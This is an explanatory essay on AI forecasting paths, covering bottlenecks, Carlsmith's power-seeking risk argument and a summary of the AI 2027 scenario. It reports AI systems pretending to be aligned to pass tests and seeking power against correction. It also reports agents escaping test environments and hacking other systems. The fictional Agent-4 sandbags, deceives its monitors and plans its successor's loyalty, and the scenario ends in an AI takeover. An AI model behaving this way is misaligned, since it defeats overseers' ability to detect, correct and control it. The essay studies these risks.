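# From present AI to long-run outcomes: the causal steps, bottlenecks and decision points

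## What a path from present AI to a long-run outcome consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing code or reading medical scans. Forecasts of where it leads differ widely. Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, followed by either explosive economic growth or the end of human control. Others expect AI to be more like electricity, bringing large changes over several decades while people stay in charge. Both groups start from the same systems but disagree about the path, which is the ordered set of causal steps that leads from present AI to a long-run condition of the world.

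Spelling out the steps behind a forecast of human-level AI by 2035 lets readers see if a particular step fails before then. Without the steps, they have little to check until 2035.

### The parts of a path

Imagine an insurance company whose clerks handle claims by hand. A manager predicts that in fifteen years the company will be unable to settle a claim without AI. Her path has three steps:

- If a model reads claims as accurately as the clerks do, the company will let it draft the decisions.
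- If the model drafts the decisions, the company will stop hiring trainees.
- If the company stops hiring trainees, the people who know how to judge a claim will retire without successors.

A step is a single causal claim that if one thing happens, another follows. A milestone is an observable event or capability that marks a step as completed, such as the day the first machine-drafted letters go out. A bottleneck is a slow or scarce input that limits the pace of the whole process, however fast the rest becomes. For example, the law might require a person to check and sign every refusal, and checking might take as long as it did before. A decision point is a moment when an identifiable person or body can choose between courses that lead to different outcomes. Here it is the board meeting on the trainee scheme, which is easy to miss in the manager's path because "the company will stop hiring"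 sounds like a forecast rather than a choice. An end state is a long-run condition that tends to persist once reached. When the last experienced clerk has left, nobody remains to teach a new one, and the company would need years to get back to where it was.

The signing rule matters more than it might seem. Suppose reading and drafting take 90 of every 100 hours the clerks work, and checking and signing take the other 10. A model makes the reading and drafting ten times faster. The 90 hours shrink to 9, the signing still takes 10, and the office now needs 19 hours where it needed 100. That is about 5.3 times faster, a long way short of ten. In general, if a share *s* of the work goes *f* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole goes

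1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*)

times faster, a result that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. With *s* at 0.9, raising *f* from 10 to 100 brings the speed-up to about 9.2. Even instantaneous drafting would bring it only to 10, since the ten hours of signing remain.

The ceiling is 1/(1 − *s*), so it depends only on the part that does not speed up. If software takes over half the checking as well, *s* becomes 0.95 and the ceiling doubles to 20. At 0.99 it is 100. If one person expects AI to do 95 per cent of some kind of research and another expects 99.9 per cent, their ceilings are 20 and 1,000, even though they may think they nearly agree.

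The formula assumes that the mix of work is fixed, but real organisations can change it. The insurer could lobby to have a person check only a sample of refusals, or hire more people to sign. A large dispute about AI depends on whether this assumption holds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US policy research organisation RAND, describes a "persistent bottleneck" view, on which a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate AI research from superintelligence, because hardware, data or theoretical insight would limit progress. Critics reply that very capable systems could find ways around such obstacles, and so deny that *s* stays fixed.

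### Capability, deployment, transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from laboratory to society into three stages. Capability means a system with some ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment means widely used products or workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

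Evidence for one stage is weak evidence for the next. A test score shows what a model can do in a test, but not whether anyone outside the company can use it, since law, regulation or the company's own strategy may prevent access. Similarly, the number of people using a model is weak evidence of its economic effect. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, yet Sarma and colleagues report that researchers who tracked the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024. They also cite a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers worked 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed they had worked 20 per cent faster. The tools in both studies are long out of date, so neither result is much evidence of AI's effect now. But the trial still gives a good reason not to treat users' impressions as a measurement, because the developers were wrong even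 about the direction of the effect.

The length of the gaps between stages is uncertain. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will follow similar lags, because software can reach customers almost immediately over the internet and sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. They also point out that some apparent disagreements are about different stages. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

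The stages also call for different decisions. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, so security measures have to be based on what models can do. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour policy can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, provided that governments have already built the unemployment insurance and retraining programmes they would need, which takes years.

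A well-known survey shows how easily people confuse the stages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The 50 per cent date for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, was 2116.

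Both questions were about capability and carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the questionnaire does not support reading the 69 years between these dates as the time society needs to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues come close to that reading when they write that the later estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and that it may be an effect of how they framed the questions. In the preprint of the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have read adoption into the occupations question despite the instruction.

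So the gap between the two dates shows that a change of wording can move a forecast by decades. It does not measure a deployment lag. Anyone who quotes one of the dates should say which question was asked. The answers also go out of date quickly. A year earlier, the same two questions had produced 2060 and 2164.

In December 2026, AI's capabilities are well ahead of its measured effects on the economy. The strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Methods for aligning these models with their developers' intentions and for monitoring them remain imperfect. AI has more than a billion users, but early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues judged that AI tools made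 some workers more productive but that aggregate statistics did not yet show it.

### Where paths end

Most long-run accounts of AI finish in one of five conditions:

- AI takeover: AI systems gain control of the world against people's wishes, and people cannot win it back.
- Rule by a small group: a few people in a company or government use AI to hold power that nobody else can check.
- Gradual loss of human influence: firms, states and individuals hand more and more work and decisions to AI, without any seizure of power, until people have little say.
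- Shared abundance: AI makes goods, medicine and free time plentiful, and institutions spread them widely.
- Ordinary technological change: AI matters as much as earlier great inventions did, and societies adapt to it as they adapted to those.

Calling any of these outcomes an end state implies that it lasts, which needs its own argument. Someone who predicts a takeover has to explain both how it would happen and why nobody could later undo it. The same applies to predictions of lasting abundance. Ordinary technological change is the exception, because it leaves the future open and may be only a stage on the way to one of the other outcomes.

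### The forms that analysis takes

An analyst can present a path as a list of steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI could disempower humanity takes this form. Five steps at 80 per cent each give about 33 per cent. The method is attractive because readers can substitute their own numbers. But if the steps tend to happen together and the analyst forgets to raise the later probabilities to reflect this, a long list makes the product too low. The product also covers only one route to the outcome.

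A dated scenario, such as the month-by-month AI 2027, describes one path in detail. The dates make it easy to check against events. But each added detail makes the exact story less likely, so some details will almost certainly turn out wrong, and readers have to judge which errors damage the causal argument.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote scenarios instead. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. They differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control the most advanced systems. According to the Centre, the team chose the scenarios by starting with 25 parameters that could change important decisions and keeping nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. The team then turned each parameter into a yes-or-no question.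 One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, and another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

Nine such questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team struck out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mostly by checking two or three answers at a time. For example, ruling out every combination that has an escalating US–China race but no automated AI research removes 128. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten narratives and revised these with help from 20 outside experts.

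This procedure produces varied scenarios, but the number that end badly doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is. The team considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided against it. It also left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are not misused on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

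The forks between endings are more useful, because they separate choices from facts about the technology. In Plateau, the ending depends on whether one enormous training run in 2027 pays off, which nobody can decide. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the fork in Big AI is a decision point. The US government restricts open-weight models in both endings. In one, Europe responds by building a competitive industry. In the other, the American order also binds cloud providers abroad, and Europe ends up dependent on a few American firms. However, the stories stop in 2029 or 2032, and few of the endings describe conditions that would last. One version of Plateau, for example, ends with investors cautiously coming back. Plateau's timeline is also already wrong, because AI capabilities did not level off by late 2026 as they do in the story.

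A quantitative model describes the path with equations rather than a narrative. Sarma and colleagues discuss one by the researcher Tom Davidson, which starts from compute, the computing hardware and processing that AI needs. Its inputs include how readily AI can substitute for human researchers, how quickly hardware gets cheaper and how efficient training becomes. It produces a range of estimates for how long AI would take to go from human-level to far superhuman. These estimates depend largely on the assumed speed of automation, so the model is weak as a prediction but useful for identifying what the argument is about. As of early 2026, no independent team had systematically replicated the model.

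An analyst can also start from the goal and reason backwards, a method planners call backcasting. AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal for a US–China slowdown, takes this approach. RAND (2025) describes a June 2024 workshop that combined backcasting with history, with participants placing themselves in a future they wanted and describing pathways that could lead there. Backcasting highlights decision points because a plan has to name who does what, but it can't guarantee that the people named will agree to do it.

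## Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI could disempower humanity

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out in full the argument that AI might one day take control from humans, and puts a probability on every step. Many people had already argued this, but few had done it in such detail. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. He asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all of humanity without anyone having intended it. His first estimate was about 5 per cent.

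Carlsmith's argument covers only one kind of failure, in which AI systems that make plans have goals their developers did not intend. Such a system would do better at almost any goal if it had more money, hardware or influence and nobody could switch it off. It therefore has a reason to work against the people trying to correct it, whereas the fallout from a reactor meltdown does not resist being cleaned up. Carlsmith leaves out other dangers, such as a dictator with obedient AI.

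### The systems in question

Carlsmith does not use AGI or superintelligence as his threshold. He defines "APS systems", which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
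- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off, about as well as a person could, and it would use the answers in its plans.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but models only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't an APS system either, unless it writes the plan to achieve some objective of its own. But an APS system doesn't have to beat people at everything, and several smaller systems working together can count as one.

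### The six premises

Carlsmith calls his steps premises. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. Timelines (65 per cent): by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80 per cent): there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40 per cent): it will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy.
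4. High-impact failure (65 per cent): some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment (40 per cent): this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe (95 per cent): the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

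The probability that all six are true is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The premises need not be independent for this to work, provided that each number really is conditional on the earlier ones.

The alignment premise is that building a safe system would be harder than building a dangerous one that looks good enough to release. It is false if the two are about equally hard, even if building a safe system is difficult. Carlsmith considers only how a system behaves in the situations it would actually meet after release, which is a lower standard than good behaviour in every possible situation. He worried that developers train AI by searching for systems that score well on measurable behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, that tests would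 reveal many problems, and that managers would have legal and commercial reasons not to release a system they distrusted. A system could get past the tests and managers by pretending to be aligned. He considered this possible but fairly specific behaviour, since the system would have to care about being deployed and escape detection.

The threshold of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give warning first, so the premise holds only if people respond to them inadequately. He still gave the premise a 65 per cent probability, because some developers would be less careful than others and competition would push the careful ones to take less care too.

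Getting from there to disempowerment is much harder. A system that seeks power still has to obtain computers, money, labour and perhaps factories, while governments, companies and other AI systems try to stop it. Carlsmith expected serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, and pointed out that societies have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. He thought efforts to correct the problem could fail if AI improved too fast, if safe systems were much less competitive than risky ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until misbehaving was worth the risk.

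### From 5 per cent to more than 10

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gave the main reason. A 65 per cent chance of APS systems arriving and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe implied about 92 per cent confidence that things would be fine once such systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel that safe.

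So he mostly corrected an old judgment rather than responding to a discovery about AI. He suspects he should have seen the problem in 2021. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If someone's estimate is 5 per cent but they see a 60 per cent chance that it will later be 10 per cent or higher, that average is at least 6 per cent, so they should already have raised their estimate. In general, nobody should think their estimate is more likely than not to double. Carlsmith says he may have received enough worrying evidence in between, but is equally prepared to say that he "was just wrong".

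But some predictable increases are reasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80 per cent sure that there is a waterfall ahead and 10 per cent sure that it would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will tell you so. You travel the mile and see no sign, so your risk is now 10 per cent, although you have learned nothing about the waterfall's size.

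The same thing happens if the timelines and incentives premises come true. The remaining four give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

and the estimate has doubled without any bad news about alignment.

This calculation leaves the last four numbers unchanged, which isn't quite right. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for alignment difficulty was effectively an average over all the possible arrival dates for APS systems before 2070, and he noted that fifty years is a long time for research to make progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the figure should be 50 per cent if they arrive early and 30 per cent if they arrive late, and that both are equally likely, which gives the average of 40. Once we know that they are arriving early, we should use 50, and the product rises to about 12 per cent. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 for a disaster to happen. It might help in one respect,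 because researchers can already study the predecessors of a system developed from today's models, which they could not have done for an unknown design from the 2060s.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover, reviewed the report. According to a summary of his replies in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to update the probability of the first premise without updating the others.

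### The dispute over multiplying

If each of the six steps has a probability of 90 per cent, multiplying them gives 53 per cent. At 85 per cent per step the result is 38 per cent, and at 95 it is 74. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim about 2050 should be 85 or 95 per cent, so a small bias in every estimate can halve or double the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, thinks the bias usually makes estimates too low, and named it the multiple-stage fallacy. In one of his examples, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about even odds at each stage and arrived at a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

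Carlsmith lists three ways in which this kind of reasoning can go wrong. First, people may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, the warning shots did not produce an adequate response, and estimates of the chance of recovery should take that into account. Second, people are reluctant to assign 99 per cent to anything, so every extra step lowers the final probability. Third, catastrophe could come by another route, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident or built one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

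A related complaint, which Soares shares, is that catastrophe may be the wrong outcome to break into steps. Suppose that staying in control requires six things to go right, each with a probability of 90 per cent. Humanity then has a 53 per cent chance of being safe, and the risk is 47 per cent. Breaking an outcome into steps tends to lower the probability assigned to it.

Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and that a short argument can hide this. He also tried a version with only three premises: APS systems are feasible (65 per cent), safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones (35 per cent), and the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). The product is again about 5 per cent. When he restates the premises so that each is a way of avoiding disaster, he gets about a 95 per cent chance of safety. He admits that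 these checks are of limited use because he was already used to his six numbers.

Soares provides a better check. He filled in the same three premises with 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which gives 77 per cent. That is about fifteen times Carlsmith's answer, and the method cannot explain the gap because both used the same number of stages and the same arithmetic. Timelines account for little of it. Soares is nearly three times as confident as Carlsmith that alignment is the harder problem, and nearly five times as confident that misaligned systems would then win. He expects that an AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else just by thinking deeply enough, for instance by designing molecular machines that kill people. He thinks 77 per cent is a bit low, partly because he may have committed the multiple-stage fallacy himself.

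The opposite worry is that a chain of plausible steps is too persuasive. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, a woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. The vivid detail misled most of them into judging that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Carlsmith had this worry about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He added that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues selected for being worried about AI.

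Multiplying probabilities is a good defence against this second error, because each added detail lowers the estimate. But a low estimate for a detailed scenario doesn't show that its outcome is improbable. For example, a certain company's model may be extremely unlikely to escape in a certain month, even if some model will probably escape in some year.

I would not put much weight on the total in either direction.

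Carlsmith's estimate ranged from about 1 per cent with optimistic inputs to about 40 per cent with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates, and the same advice applies to this argument. The separate premises are more useful than their combined probability because they show where people disagree.

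### Where the estimates diverge

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, how likely each of the six premises was. Carlsmith (2023) published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows the superforecasters' median estimate for each premise beside Carlsmith's original estimate, with the running product of each column.

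| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's estimates imply a 14 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, close to the superforecasters' 10 per cent. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, but far less pessimistic about what follows such a disaster. His estimates imply a 38 per cent chance that it leads to existential catastrophe, and theirs imply 2 per cent.

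When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole argument directly, their median was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Yudkowsky would predict a difference in this direction. Part of it may be an artefact, since multiplying a group's medians need not give the group's median answer. Either way, the fivefold difference is much smaller than the gap between 1 per cent and Soares's 77 per cent.

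Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, worked through the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and estimated the risk at 3 per cent, which he then revised to about 4. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he was more optimistic than Carlsmith about remedies. The philosopher David Thorstad, another reviewer, gave 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad now thinks even this is too high, and doubts that anyone can sensibly estimate the risk.

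Thorstad mainly disputes instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful and therefore pursue it. *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the claim that power is useful to agents from the claim that they will pursue it. More money would help most people with most of their plans, yet few people rob banks. Similarly, the fact that power would help an AI system doesn't establish that the system will try to get it, let alone that it will try to take it from all of humanity. Some researchers have offered mathematical theorems to close this gap, but Thorstad argues that the leading ones fail. If he is right, the alignment and high-impact failure premises need support from the way developers actually train AI, because a general argument about rational agents will not supply it. The disagreement has been friendly. Thorstad co-edited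 the Oxford volume that includes Carlsmith's *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which is less than half the length of the original report.

### What the evidence from 2025 and 2026 adds

The timelines premise is now close to true, more than forty years before the deadline. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Today's agents can plan, and the models behind them can explain what would follow if someone shut them down. In parts of mathematics they outperform the best specialists. The remaining doubt is whether they can almost fully automate a task that brings real power, such as running a research programme, because people still direct much of that work.

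The incentives premise looks even more likely to be true, because the leading companies are competing to sell general-purpose agents. Carlsmith's main doubt about it was that collections of narrow, specialised tools might do the valuable work instead.

Evidence on alignment is mixed. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk predate large language models, and that models trained to imitate human text behave in ways that don't fit those arguments. This is good evidence against the idea of a machine that pursues one simple goal regardless of the consequences. It weakens Carlsmith's argument less, because he did not assume that a system's goals are simple, constant or long-term.

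Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. The agents gained access that nobody intended, but it is less clear that they did so to acquire power for later use rather than by pursuing their task too aggressively. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was probably low. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, so this reassurance will weaken as the models improve.

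No AI failure has come close to causing $1 trillion of damage. The incidents so far are the kind of warning shot that Carlsmith expected, so the response to them matters more than their cost. The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%: here's why* describes a "flurry of interest" among AI companies and officials after a series of loss-of-control events, but puts the chance that this will be enough at only 30 per cent, which is one person's guess. One reason for more optimism than a year earlier, according to the post, is that dangers now seem more likely to emerge gradually than all at once.

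There is almost no direct evidence so far about whether AI will disempower humanity. Current systems have not taken over, but they probably could not, so this is weak evidence about stronger ones. The premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends largely on values, so testing models will not settle it. Someone who expects the AI systems that replace us to have good lives may think that less would be lost.

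### Deployment decisions and the weakest premise

The high-impact failure premise depends most directly on decisions to deploy. Under the alignment premise, a system looks attractive to deploy but is dangerous, and high-impact failure requires somebody to deploy it. One company can hold back its own system, but the high-impact failure premise is false only if every developer with a comparable system is careful enough. Disempowerment depends on a longer series of choices about whether to withdraw systems after the first serious failure and whether to keep connecting them to laboratories, factories and weapons. The timelines and catastrophe premises do not depend on deployment. Decisions about what to train and how to contain it during testing also matter because, as the escapes from test environments show, a system can do harm before anyone has decided to release it.

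Disempowerment is the weakest premise. Carlsmith gave it 40 per cent, the same as alignment difficulty, but researchers can study alignment in existing models. The superforecasters' figure for disempowerment is an eighth of his, and Soares also disagrees with him most on this premise. Much of the disagreement probably comes from people picturing different systems. An APS system may outperform people at only a few tasks. Forty per cent seems high for such a system when the world has just lost a trillion dollars and is trying to find the cause, but low for a superintelligence. The probability depends heavily on how much time passes between the first systems that cause serious harm and the far more capable ones that follow, and on whether people can use that time to correct their mistakes.

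## AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which an AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives nine months later, in December. Depending on how a committee votes in October 2027, by the end of 2030 in this scenario either nearly everyone is dead, or poverty is over and people are settling the solar system.

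The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

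When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. The title is easy to misread as a prediction that AGI would probably arrive by then, but they have since added a note that their medians were later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, the years before it 10 per cent in total, and spreads the other 70 per cent thinly over the following decades. That makes 2027 the most likely single year, but leaves a 70 per cent chance that AGI arrives later.

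### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. The technical part of the path has four steps:

- If AI agents become good at coding, OpenBrain will use them to speed up its own research.
- If agents take over the coding completely, the company will find better algorithms several times faster. It will also have enough programming labour to build training environments that teach the research skills the agents still lack.
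- If AI takes over the research as well, each generation will design the next one faster than people can follow.
- If this goes on for a few months, the result will be superintelligence.

The scenario and its supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), give each stage a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

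| Date in the story | System | Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4, rising to 10 by June |
| August–September 2027 | Agent-4 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25, rising to 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 |
| December 2027 | Agent-5, improved | Superintelligence | 2,000 |

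A superhuman coder does the programming work of the best human coder in AI research, but 30 times faster and in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the company's median researcher. Superintelligence requires a similar lead in every cognitive task. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress, so a tenfold multiplier makes overall AI progress only about five times faster.

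Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make AI research only 5 times faster, because coding is only part of the work. They suppose that coding itself becomes about a hundred times faster, but somebody still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results. Faster coding could ease that bottleneck in several ways. The company could put all its compute behind its best project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished, and this might make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. It could also run smaller experiments, lose fewer of them to bugs and test more variables at once. After lowering the estimate because identical copies share blind spots, they get 5.8 and settle on 5.

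Amdahl's law gives a rough check on this estimate. With a fixed mix of work, making coding a hundred times faster makes research as a whole five times faster only if coding takes up about 81 per cent of the time. AI 2027 doesn't claim that it does, but its estimate depends on the company reorganising its research around faster coding. Anyone who doubts that the company could do this should expect a smaller overall speedup.

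For the superhuman AI researcher, the same kind of list gave 417. The authors rejected this because it felt too high, and used surveys instead. They start with human researchers who all work 30 times faster. Each one now has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of working time, which the authors guess, from small informal polls, would cut progress to 22 per cent of what it would otherwise be. That leaves a factor of about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 3, and making them all as good as the best one multiplies it by 2.5. Shared blind spots then remove about half:

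7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

Another survey, of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, led to an estimate of 24 after some adjustments. Both calculations use the same 2.5, derived from the answers of eight of the authors' friends in the industry, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

To get dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step would take people working without AI on a fixed stock of hardware, and then apply the multipliers. Going from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would probably take people four years, but about four months with AI. The next step would take 19 years without AI and about four months with it, and the last would take 95 years without AI and two months with it. Their 80 per cent range for the last step runs from a few days to more than a century.

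So the path depends most on the third step, AI taking over the research. *When Decades Become Days*, a critique on the technology blog Second Thoughts, describes what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require: AI could choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, stop losing half its experiments to bugs and use 25 times less compute per experiment. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the scenario needs something close to all of them within months.

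### Theft, rivalry and a suspicious model

In the scenario, competition with China forces a choice between speed and safety, which fast research alone would not do. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain and has far less compute. Beijing starts pooling its AI researchers and chips around DeepCent. Its spies expect to succeed only once, so they have to decide when to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

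In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's model. They use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in small pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. The White House had just considered nationalising OpenBrain but settled for stricter security, which comes too late to prevent the theft. American cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, although OpenBrain has twice its compute.

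The theft affects later events because it shortens OpenBrain's lead. A company six months ahead could pause for three months and stay ahead, but a company two months ahead has to assume that any pause will help its rival catch up.

The government gets involved gradually. The Defense Department signs a contract in late 2026, and officials take a serious interest when they see how well Agent-2 can hack. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander expected AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism did. By August 2027 the White House has contingency plans to seize rival companies' data centres and to bomb Chinese ones. Diplomats also consider an arms control treaty, but officials prefer to extend the American lead.

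Meanwhile OpenBrain's training goes wrong. Most of it rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but the training cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Agent-4 ends up pursuing research success and influence, and treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It does not need to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

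The safety team suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned because adding random noise to it improves its performance on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, unless the model was using some of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. The team has also deliberately trained misaligned models and found that its methods would not reliably detect or fix the misalignment. None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes raise false alarms, and the training experiments were on other models.

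### The October vote

A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House, which also fears OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee to run the project jointly with the company. Company leaders and several government employees sit on the committee. Its 6–4 decision implies ten votes, but the story doesn't give the split between company and government. No independent scientist, legislator or foreign government has a seat.

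The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Some quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without changing Agent-4's goals. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which gains the trust of officials by being the best adviser they have ever had. In November, China, three months behind and frightened by its own safety researchers, offers large concessions in exchange for a mutual pause, but the president refuses. According to the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

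The takeover is slow. Through 2028 the AIs on each side persuade their government that the other side is building terrible weapons, and robot factories spread through special economic zones. In 2029 the two systems negotiate a peace treaty and merge into a single successor that serves neither country. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

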